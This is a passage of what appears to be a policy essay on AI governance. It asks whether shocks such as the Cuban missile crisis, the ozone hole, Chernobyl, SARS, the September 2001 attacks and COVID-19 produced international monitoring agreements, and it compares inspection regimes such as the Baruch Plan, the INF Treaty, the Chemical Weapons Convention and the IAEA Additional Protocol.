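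*The Battle of Montreal* (2019) names the United States and UNEP among the main proponents. The main opponent was the European Community, whose large chemical companies had close ties to their governments. According to the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, his team found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Poorer countries had other priorities, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

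The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave poorer countries extra time. To penalise states that stayed out, it required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and, from 1993, limited exports to them.

The treaty's members report how much of each chemical they produce, import and export, and others can question the figures. That puts the treaty at step 3, though it ended up transforming whole industries. It did not need factory inspections from the start because the trade left records in more than one country.

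Popular accounts assume that the ozone hole influenced the negotiators. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from a Canadian think tank, links leaders' action to public awareness of the hole, and Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* emphasizes that only two years passed between the hole's discovery and the treaty. The Option Space also treats the hole as a warning shot that made the problem urgent after industry had lobbied against action for ten years.

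Benedick's testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), gave a different account. According to Benedick, most scientists at the time of the talks regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models of ozone loss and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant loss over the latitudes where most people live, and the models predicted none worldwide for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Governments accepted large costs to guard against a danger that was still theoretical. He called the protocol preventive action rather than a response to harm.

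Benedick's account carries weight because he took part in the negotiations, but he was also trying to persuade senators who were considering climate change that governments can act early, and a treaty signed before there was proof supported his argument. His claim and the popular one are partly compatible, since the ozone hole could have alarmed ministers and voters while negotiators kept it out of their scientific case. The dates partly support Benedick, because the talks, the institution and the target year all came before the discovery. Nobody can rule out that European governments would have resisted longer if they had never heard of the hole.

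The ozone hole led much more directly to the tightening of the Montreal Protocol than to the protocol itself. While diplomats were settling the last compromises in Montreal, a scientific expedition was flying instruments over Antarctica. About two weeks after the signing, it announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were to blame and that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere. Governments then extended the protocol from 8 chemicals to more than 90 and brought the deadlines forward.

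### SARS and the health regulations

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002. China did not tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak until February 2003, and the WHO issued a worldwide alert on 12 March. The disease killed nearly 800 people before governments contained it that July.

When SARS broke out, the International Health Regulations obliged states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members had asked for a revision in 1995, after outbreaks of plague in India and Ebola in what was then Zaire, but the work had moved slowly. After SARS, the WHO secretariat circulated a full draft in January 2004. The World Health Assembly, where all member states sit, adopted the new regulations 26 months after the SARS alert, on 23 May 2005.

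Under the 2005 regulations, a state must notify the WHO of any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever the disease, within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, and ask the government to confirm them. If the government refuses help, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. These provisions address what went wrong with SARS. They put the regulations at step 2 and go somewhat further, because outsiders no longer depend entirely on the government's word. But the WHO has no right to send investigators into a country without its consent.

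The revised International Health Regulations, which entered into force in June 2007, are binding, although The Option Space describes the revision as having stayed within existing frameworks instead of creating a binding treaty. Under the WHO's constitution, regulations that the assembly adopts apply to every member that does not reject them within a fixed period. The revision therefore avoided most of the slow ratification process.

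### The attacks of September 2001

Security Council Resolution 1373 came more quickly than any other text in this group. Led by the United States, the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks. It orders all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them safe haven. It also asked each government to report to a new committee within 90 days on the steps it had taken, and every UN member eventually sent at least one report.

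In 1999 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism, but only four states had become parties to it by the day of the attacks. The Council took central duties from the convention and imposed them on all states at once. The UN Charter lets the Council's fifteen members make decisions that bind all other UN members when they find a threat to peace, so no other government had to sign or ratify anything.

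The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, two years and seven months after the September 11 attacks, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups. The attacks made that danger vivid, but they were not the resolution's only cause. President George W. Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003, and early in 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every state to outlaw the making or possession of these weapons by private groups and to keep adequate control over materials, borders and exports.

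Resolution 1540 is closer in subject matter than any other text here to the preventive policing that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need. It concerns small groups and requires governments to control laboratories and companies. But outsiders learn little from it. Governments describe their own laws to a committee, the resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures without defining either word, and many states missed the six-month deadline for their first report. Both resolutions are at step 3. They also depend on the agreement of the Council's five permanent members, any of which can veto a text aimed at itself. The wars and the growth in surveillance were much larger responses to the attacks, and they happened outside these resolutions.

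### Were the fast agreements also the least intrusive?

| Shock | Agreement or body | Time taken | Prepared beforehand | Led by | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline | 8 months | US proposal of April 1962 | United States and Soviet Union | 1 |
| Missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | Talks since 1958, Western draft of August 1962 | United States and Britain | None |
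| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months | Plan of 1977, Vienna Convention of March 1985 | United States and UNEP | 3 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two IAEA conventions | 5 months | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | IAEA | 2 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | WANO | 3 years | American operators' institute of 1979 | Plant operators | 3 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years 2 months | Voluntary safety codes since 1974 | European Community and IAEA | 3 |
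| Attacks of September 2001 | Resolution 1373 | 17 days | Convention of 1999 | United States | 3 |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Resolution 1540 | 2 years 7 months | Resolution 1373 as a model | United States | 3 |
| SARS, March 2003 | International Health Regulations | 2 years 2 months | Revision begun in 1995 | WHO | 2 |

Texts finished sooner after a shock tended to be less intrusive. Counting the two IAEA conventions separately, states finished five of these texts within a year of the shock, and four of those are at step 2 or lower. Of the five that took longer, four are at step 3. Resolution 1373 is an exception, since it was the fastest and is among the highest on the scale, but the Council did not need the consent of most of the states it was binding. No step 3 arrangement in the table was made in less than two years without that power. Ten texts from five shocks are too few to support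 a firm rule, and somebody else might place one or two of them a step higher or lower.

Waiting longer did not bring inspectors, though. None of the ten regimes reached step 4, including the safety convention that took eight years. The test ban is the closest to a fair comparison, because the same governments were discussing both a complete ban with inspections and a limited ban without them, before and after the same near-miss. They signed the limited ban. States did not sign a complete ban that provides for visits on demand until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

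The two treaties that changed behaviour most, the Montreal Protocol and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, required little or no access to any country's territory. Fallout crosses borders and CFCs passed through customs, so other countries could check a good deal from outside. Governments left out activities that outsiders could see little of, such as underground tests. A similar treaty for a new technology would depend on how much of that technology other countries could observe from outside.

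All of these texts built on earlier work, but the shocks contributed to them in different degrees. Chernobyl's effect is the clearest, since governments had put off a binding convention on nuclear accidents in the early 1980s and signed two within months of the explosion. After September 2001, a convention with four parties became a set of duties for every country. The effect of SARS is harder to separate from a revision that had already been under way for eight years, and the target date for the Montreal Protocol was set before the shock. In all these cases, governments first adopted something close to an existing draft. No draft that included inspectors was ready in 1986, 2001 or 2003, and the superpowers dropped the one that existed in 1962.

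## Why did other shocks produce little or nothing?

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed what the new weapon could do. Ten months later, the United States offered to hand over its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, to an international authority. The plan was far more intrusive than any of the regimes in the previous section, and it was never adopted. It is the closest precedent for judging whether a shock will lead to international inspections, because it involved a dangerous technology and two rivals who could not dictate terms to each other.

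### A plan to own the dangerous parts

The first steps toward international control of atomic energy came quickly. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists several reasons why radical ideas got a hearing: people expected the next war to destroy whole cities, a terrible war had just discredited ordinary politics, and scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for international control.

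The American proposal began with a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led its technical consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They finished their report in March 1946 and argued that inspection could not be the only safeguard while rival nations ran the plants (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). A country could lawfully make nuclear fuel, and inspectors would have to keep judging whether it was secretly diverting some of the fuel to bombs.

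The consultants wanted to remove the rivalry by taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of producing material for bombs. Countries could still do harmless work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. Inspection would be much easier because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own nearby.

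The consultants' design relied partly on supplying countries with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible, though people believed it was at the time.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and to add penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift punishment of any country that illegally possessed a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since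 a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months.

### Who would give something up first?

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a different plan. Countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, adds that each country would have six months to pass its own laws punishing violations. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to prevent harmful uses. The Security Council would supervise both, and the veto would remain.

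The plans differed most over the order of the steps.

| Plan | What happens early | What happens late |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | The Authority surveys and takes control of raw materials everywhere | The United States hands over its plants and bombs, on a schedule still to be negotiated |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | The Authority surveys raw materials, and countries agree inspections and punishments | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock |
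| Gromyko's plan, June 1946 | Countries ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months | Committees work out the means of control |

If the transition under Baruch's plan had taken five years, the Soviet Union would have spent most of that time with no bomb and with foreigners mapping its uranium, while the United States went on making bombs. Gromyko's plan would have left the United States with no bombs after three months and little means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building one.

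Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards: Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch's plan asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have pulled out halfway, having learned a lot and given up little. The consultants had presented this as an advantage, assuring American readers that if the plan broke down at any point in the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They left the timetable to the negotiators because they thought the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

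The Americans also had reasons for wanting adequate controls before they gave up the bomb. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. Time's article *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling his veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council's rules said.

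The Soviet position on inspection shifted, at least on paper. In July, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The historian David Holloway discusses these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and cautions that Stalin's attention to the wording does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Placing the inspectors under the Security Council would also have left them subject to the Soviet veto.

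The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947, the commission admitted to a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

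### Could a better offer have worked?

Some historians think Stalin would have refused any offer. In August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he opposed foreign missions in the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either, so this is evidence against Truman as well as Stalin.

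Others blame the American terms. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent (reviewed in Hatz, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch meant the plan as propaganda from the start.

If the terms were the main obstacle, a gentler offer should have got further. This was nearly tested in December 1945, when the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, took a looser plan to Moscow that let countries begin one stage of control before completing the previous one. The Soviet Union agreed to set up the UN commission, which committed it to very little. But Byrnes had also left out key passages on the stages, and Truman made him put them back, so the Soviet Union never had to accept or reject a generous version.

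Wu puts more weight on the growing quarrels over Europe and Asia, which made it harder for either government to think through its choices. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that all of these things mattered and add the transparency–security trade-off. Inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have shown the Americans where to bomb, and several American generals and journalists were openly arguing at the time for an attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think only a very different history could have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally armed.

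A single case cannot show which of these causes would have been enough on its own, and historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The trade-off is the most worrying explanation for later technologies because it doesn't depend on Stalin's character or Baruch's vanity.

Hiroshima frightened people, but it also showed the American and Soviet governments that the bomb worked and was worth having, an effect that the five conditions from the earlier survey leave out. Many American officials thought of the bomb as a "winning weapon" and expected to keep the lead for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Stalin sped up his own programme. After Chernobyl, by contrast, no government wanted a reactor explosion of its own, so governments gave up little by agreeing on rules about accidents.

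### Reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission, and the government reformed its nuclear regulator. In December the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards, inspects its members' plants and lets them compare their performance.

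After the Pennsylvania accident, other governments sent observers, asked for reports and changed their own emergency plans. The Option Space argues that they wanted no treaty because the accident had exposed only American failings, which the United States could fix by itself. This is mostly right, although three governments did ask for one. The accident had not spread fallout over farms in other countries, so the other governments could wait. In 1982 the IAEA began sending teams to review the safety of power plants, but only to countries that invited them.

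On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of them melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, the same as Chernobyl's. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, suggested that its experts review the safety of one reactor in ten over three years, choosing them at random, but several governments objected to compulsory reviews. The Action Plan that IAEA members endorsed that September was not binding and only encouraged them to invite reviewers. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set stricter standards for reactors, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration instead.

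Most of the fallout from Fukushima blew over the Pacific, so no neighbour suffered as Sweden and others had in 1986. The treaties already in place may also have reduced the pressure for new rules, because governments could promise to apply the existing ones better, whereas after Chernobyl there had been an obvious gap to fill. Established institutions help states to act quickly, but states can also pass them problems they do not want to deal with.

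### The anthrax letters

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add them. Under the draft, countries would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received visits to them and faced investigations on request at suspicious sites. These measures would have ranked at steps 3 to 5 on the intrusiveness scale. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that amending it would not help. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and that visits would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research.

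In September 2001, two months after the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, someone began mailing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The attacks did not revive the protocol, even though they hit the country that had blocked it and a finished draft was available. In December, at a conference to review the convention, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. The conference was suspended for a year, and when it resumed, governments agreed only to hold annual meetings.

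The United States already knew biological weapons were dangerous when it objected to the draft protocol, so proof of the danger did not answer its objection. The letters also seemed to come from an individual or small group, and the protocol dealt with states. The American government instead spent heavily on defences at home.

In 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attack came from the sort of laboratory that the protocol would have opened to visitors. The visits would probably not have stopped him, though, because visitors who arrive every few years to check a building's purpose are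 unlikely to notice one employee taking a few grams of spores. But during the several months when the attack could have led to international monitoring, most people did not know that the danger might lie in a government laboratory.

### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic had victims in every country, and the WHO already existed to convene governments. In December 2021 its members agreed to negotiate a new treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the disease appeared. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none against, and 11 abstained. Under the agreement, countries plan to prevent and prepare for outbreaks, and drug companies that take part in its sharing scheme set aside some of their vaccines and medicines for the WHO to distribute. The agreement does not allow the WHO to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel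 bans, and it has no inspectors or penalties.

After its adoption, the WHO pandemic agreement could not open for signature until governments had settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, which they planned to consider in May 2026. It would then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, one of the world's largest funders of medical research, had left the negotiations before the text was finished, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025.

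Governments also never agreed on where the virus came from. The remedy would be to control the wildlife trade if it passed to people from animals in a market, but to inspect laboratories if it escaped from one. A team of international and Chinese experts visited Wuhan in early 2021, and that July the WHO proposed a second round of studies that would include audits of laboratories there, but China refused. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the question reported that it still lacked information it had requested from China and could not rule out either explanation. Governments might have accepted laboratory inspections if they had known that a laboratory was to blame, but establishing that would have required an inspection.

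SARS killed far fewer people than COVID-19 but led to new health regulations in little over two years, with a revision already under way when it struck. A bigger disaster does not necessarily bring a stronger treaty. COVID-19 did so much damage that assigning blame for it became a serious matter between great powers.

### Why a harmless near-miss can teach the wrong lesson

All of these shocks except Three Mile Island did serious harm. A true near-miss may also fail to prompt monitoring because people may count it as a success.

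Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how students and people working for NASA respond to near-misses. In the first study, participants judged a manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but some participants read that the mission went well, others that a design fault appeared and the craft survived by luck, and others that the fault destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

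A second set of experiments tested whether near-misses change what people do next. Participants ran a simulated vehicle on Mars and had to decide whether to drive it through a dust storm. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported the figures in a 2011 article for the *Harvard Business Review*. The forecast was a 95 per cent chance of a severe storm, and the researchers told everyone that driving in it carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Only the near-miss group also read that the vehicle had come through earlier storms. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the other group. Both groups knew the risk, but the near-miss group was more comfortable with it.

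A safe outcome is sometimes a good reason to feel safer. If the drivers had known nothing about the wheels, several safe trips would have been a good reason to think the wheels were sturdy. But they already knew the size of the risk, so their mistake was to feel safer about it.

A long period without a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year from 1950 to 2024, the world would still have had a 47 per cent chance of avoiding it for all 75 years. The absence of nuclear war therefore doesn't show that the annual risk was much smaller than 1 per cent.

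The way a near-miss is described can make people more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hurricanes and oil drilling, among other hazards. People took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The Cuban missile crisis could be described as proof that leaders can manage a crisis or as proof that they nearly failed.

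These were mostly decisions by individuals on paper. Governments have specialists to study accidents, and they also worry about other governments. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports an experiment in which near-losses changed supply and demand when people were uncertain about what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued insurance. Treaty negotiators also have to guess a great deal about others, so a near-miss might affect talks even if no minister's private estimate of the danger changed. Nobody has run such an experiment with diplomats.

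### Near-misses that nobody heard about

A near-miss can't lead to international monitoring if people don't know about it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to show five incoming missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, reasoning that a real attack would not begin with so few. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. By the time a retired Soviet general described the episode in his memoirs, the Soviet Union, which might have negotiated over it, had dissolved.

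The United States kept similar secrets. In January 1961 a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Newspapers reported the crash, but the public had to wait until 2013 to read an official assessment that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. Governments hide such failures partly because a rival who knows how an alarm or safety device fails may be able to exploit the weakness, and partly to avoid embarrassment.

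Near misses that become public can also produce little. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the live screens of the American air defence command and looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers found the error within minutes, but newspapers soon reported the incident, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter. In response, the air force built a separate centre for testing its software.

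## When have states accepted inspections on their own soil?

Governments have opened weapons plants to foreign inspectors, but none of the shocks described so far led a rival state to do so. Four arrangements reached step 4 or 5 of the intrusiveness scale. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987, as relations between them improved. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took more than a decade to negotiate. The UN Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq in 1991, after Iraq had lost a war. The inspectors' findings there alarmed other governments into strengthening the IAEA's ordinary inspections in 1997, probably the best case on record of a narrow escape leading to intrusive monitoring.

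### Living beside a rival's missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces the treaty to 1979, when the Soviet Union was deploying new missiles in this range. NATO agreed to accept new American missiles in Europe and to support talks on limiting them.

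Earlier agreements covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The INF missiles were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, so counting them required inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", meaning almost unlimited access to missile-related sites. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to look for weaknesses in its weapons. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories.

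The treaty the two countries signed in December 1987 let inspectors see much less. They could check declared missile sites and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, and the Soviet team went to Magna, Utah.

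The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars, and their first stages looked alike, but the SS-20's second stage was 20 centimetres shorter. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how American inspectors told them apart without entering the plant. They patrolled the perimeter, weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and scanned the missile inside. Eight times a year they could have a canister of their choice opened.

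Eight openings didn't need to catch every hidden missile, because a single one would have made little military difference and a large hidden force would have been hard to keep secret. If the plant shipped 80 canisters in a year and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 67 per cent, even without the scanner.

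No crisis led directly to these inspections. The talks collapsed in late 1983, soon after the Soviet false alarm of that September, which was still secret. The Soviet position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders concluded that the armed forces opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Fear may still have contributed, since President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how much Soviet leaders feared the United States. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that fear of catastrophe motivated Cold War negotiators, and that such concern becomes harder to arouse the longer countries have nuclear weapons without using them.

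Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles covered by the INF Treaty by June 1991. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Governments that accept inspections when relations improve can end them when relations worsen.

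### The chemical inspections that nobody requests

Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s gave urgency to talks already under way in Geneva on a chemical weapons ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after the Cold War ended, and entered into force in April 1997. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear, chemical and biological threats, 193 states have ratified it.

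The convention combines steps 4 and 5. Under the routine part, states declare their weapons, the plants that made them and certain civilian chemical works. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check these declarations for accuracy. The rules are strictest for chemicals that are highly useful as weapons but have little industrial use. According to the American Chemical Society, the inspectors made more than 5,500 visits in over 80 countries between 1997 and June 2014, including visits to more than 2,000 industrial sites.

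Challenge inspections are for sites that a state has not declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. No great power has a veto, which largely solves the problem that Baruch struggled with in 1946.

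The inspected state may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the convention, and it can propose other ways of proving its innocence, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

As far as is known, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but didn't ask for one. One likely reason is that a request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. A search that found nothing would also help a guilty government claim to be innocent. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure that.

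Syria accepted inspectors quickly under threat of force, but its case shows how much routine inspection can miss. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and declared 26 sites. Syria's chemical weapons programme was thought to have ended under OPCW supervision by 2016, but investigators later established that the country had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In 2025 the OPCW's head told its council that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead his staff.

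After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors to look further. Officials put the number of other suspected sites at more than 100 in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to AP (2026). They found them because the new government wanted them to, and other members had not used their right to demand a search in the eleven years before. In October 2026, the OPCW warned that it might have to cut core work, including in Syria, because members had not paid their dues on time, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

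### Iraq, and what its secret changed

In 1991, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to accept inspections as part of the terms for ending the Gulf War. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN special commission, UNSCOM, and the IAEA carried out the inspections. UNSCOM could choose sites that Iraq had not declared, and a second resolution that August demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any area, record or vehicle.

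The inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA had visited Iraq's declared facilities every year and detected almost none of it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Iraq had come very close to a bomb before the war. Governments learned from this near-miss, before any disaster occurred, that the existing inspections could fail. They also knew what had failed, and the agency that could fix it already existed.

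In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that a country can add to its existing one with the agency. It extends oversight from declared nuclear material to a country's whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. According to the IAEA, inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and may take environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is therefore at step 5, at least for nuclear activities, though it does not let inspectors search a country at will.

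The protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and joining it is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both a full inspection agreement and a protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had the agreement but no protocol. Iran told the IAEA in February 2021 that it would stop applying its protocol, which shows that inspectors can lose access under a protocol too.

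The countries with nuclear weapons gave up much less. The IAEA lets them choose which of the protocol's measures to accept, and NTI reports that Russia's and China's versions give inspectors no physical access to any facility. The American version includes a national security exemption. So a narrow escape led to step 5, but mostly for countries that had already renounced the weapon. For them, stricter inspections would expose few military secrets and could reassure them about their neighbours. An agreement on advanced AI would have to bind the countries that are ahead in developing it.

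### Why an honest government might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think the transparency–security trade-off, which troubled both the Baruch Plan and the test-ban talks, is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, one country may arm in secret, and its rival can respond by attacking, arming or offering better terms. The first country also decides whether to admit inspectors.

A deal can work only if detection is likely enough to deter cheating and inspections do not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. When satellites and spies can detect cheating, countries can agree without inspectors. Otherwise they need a level of access that is enough to catch cheating but still safe for the inspected country, and there may be no such level.

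In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, the rival would notice any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. The treaty would leave neither side weaker and would save both the cost of arming. On this account, distrust alone can't explain why arms control fails, because inspections can make up for it.

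A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can clash. Suppose Northland could secretly build a banned weapon, and would gain 30 points if it got away with it and lose 20 if it were caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 60 per cent, because 40 per cent of 30 equals 60 per cent of 20. Southland's satellites have only a 20 per cent chance of detecting the weapon, so inspectors would have to raise the chance above 60 per cent.

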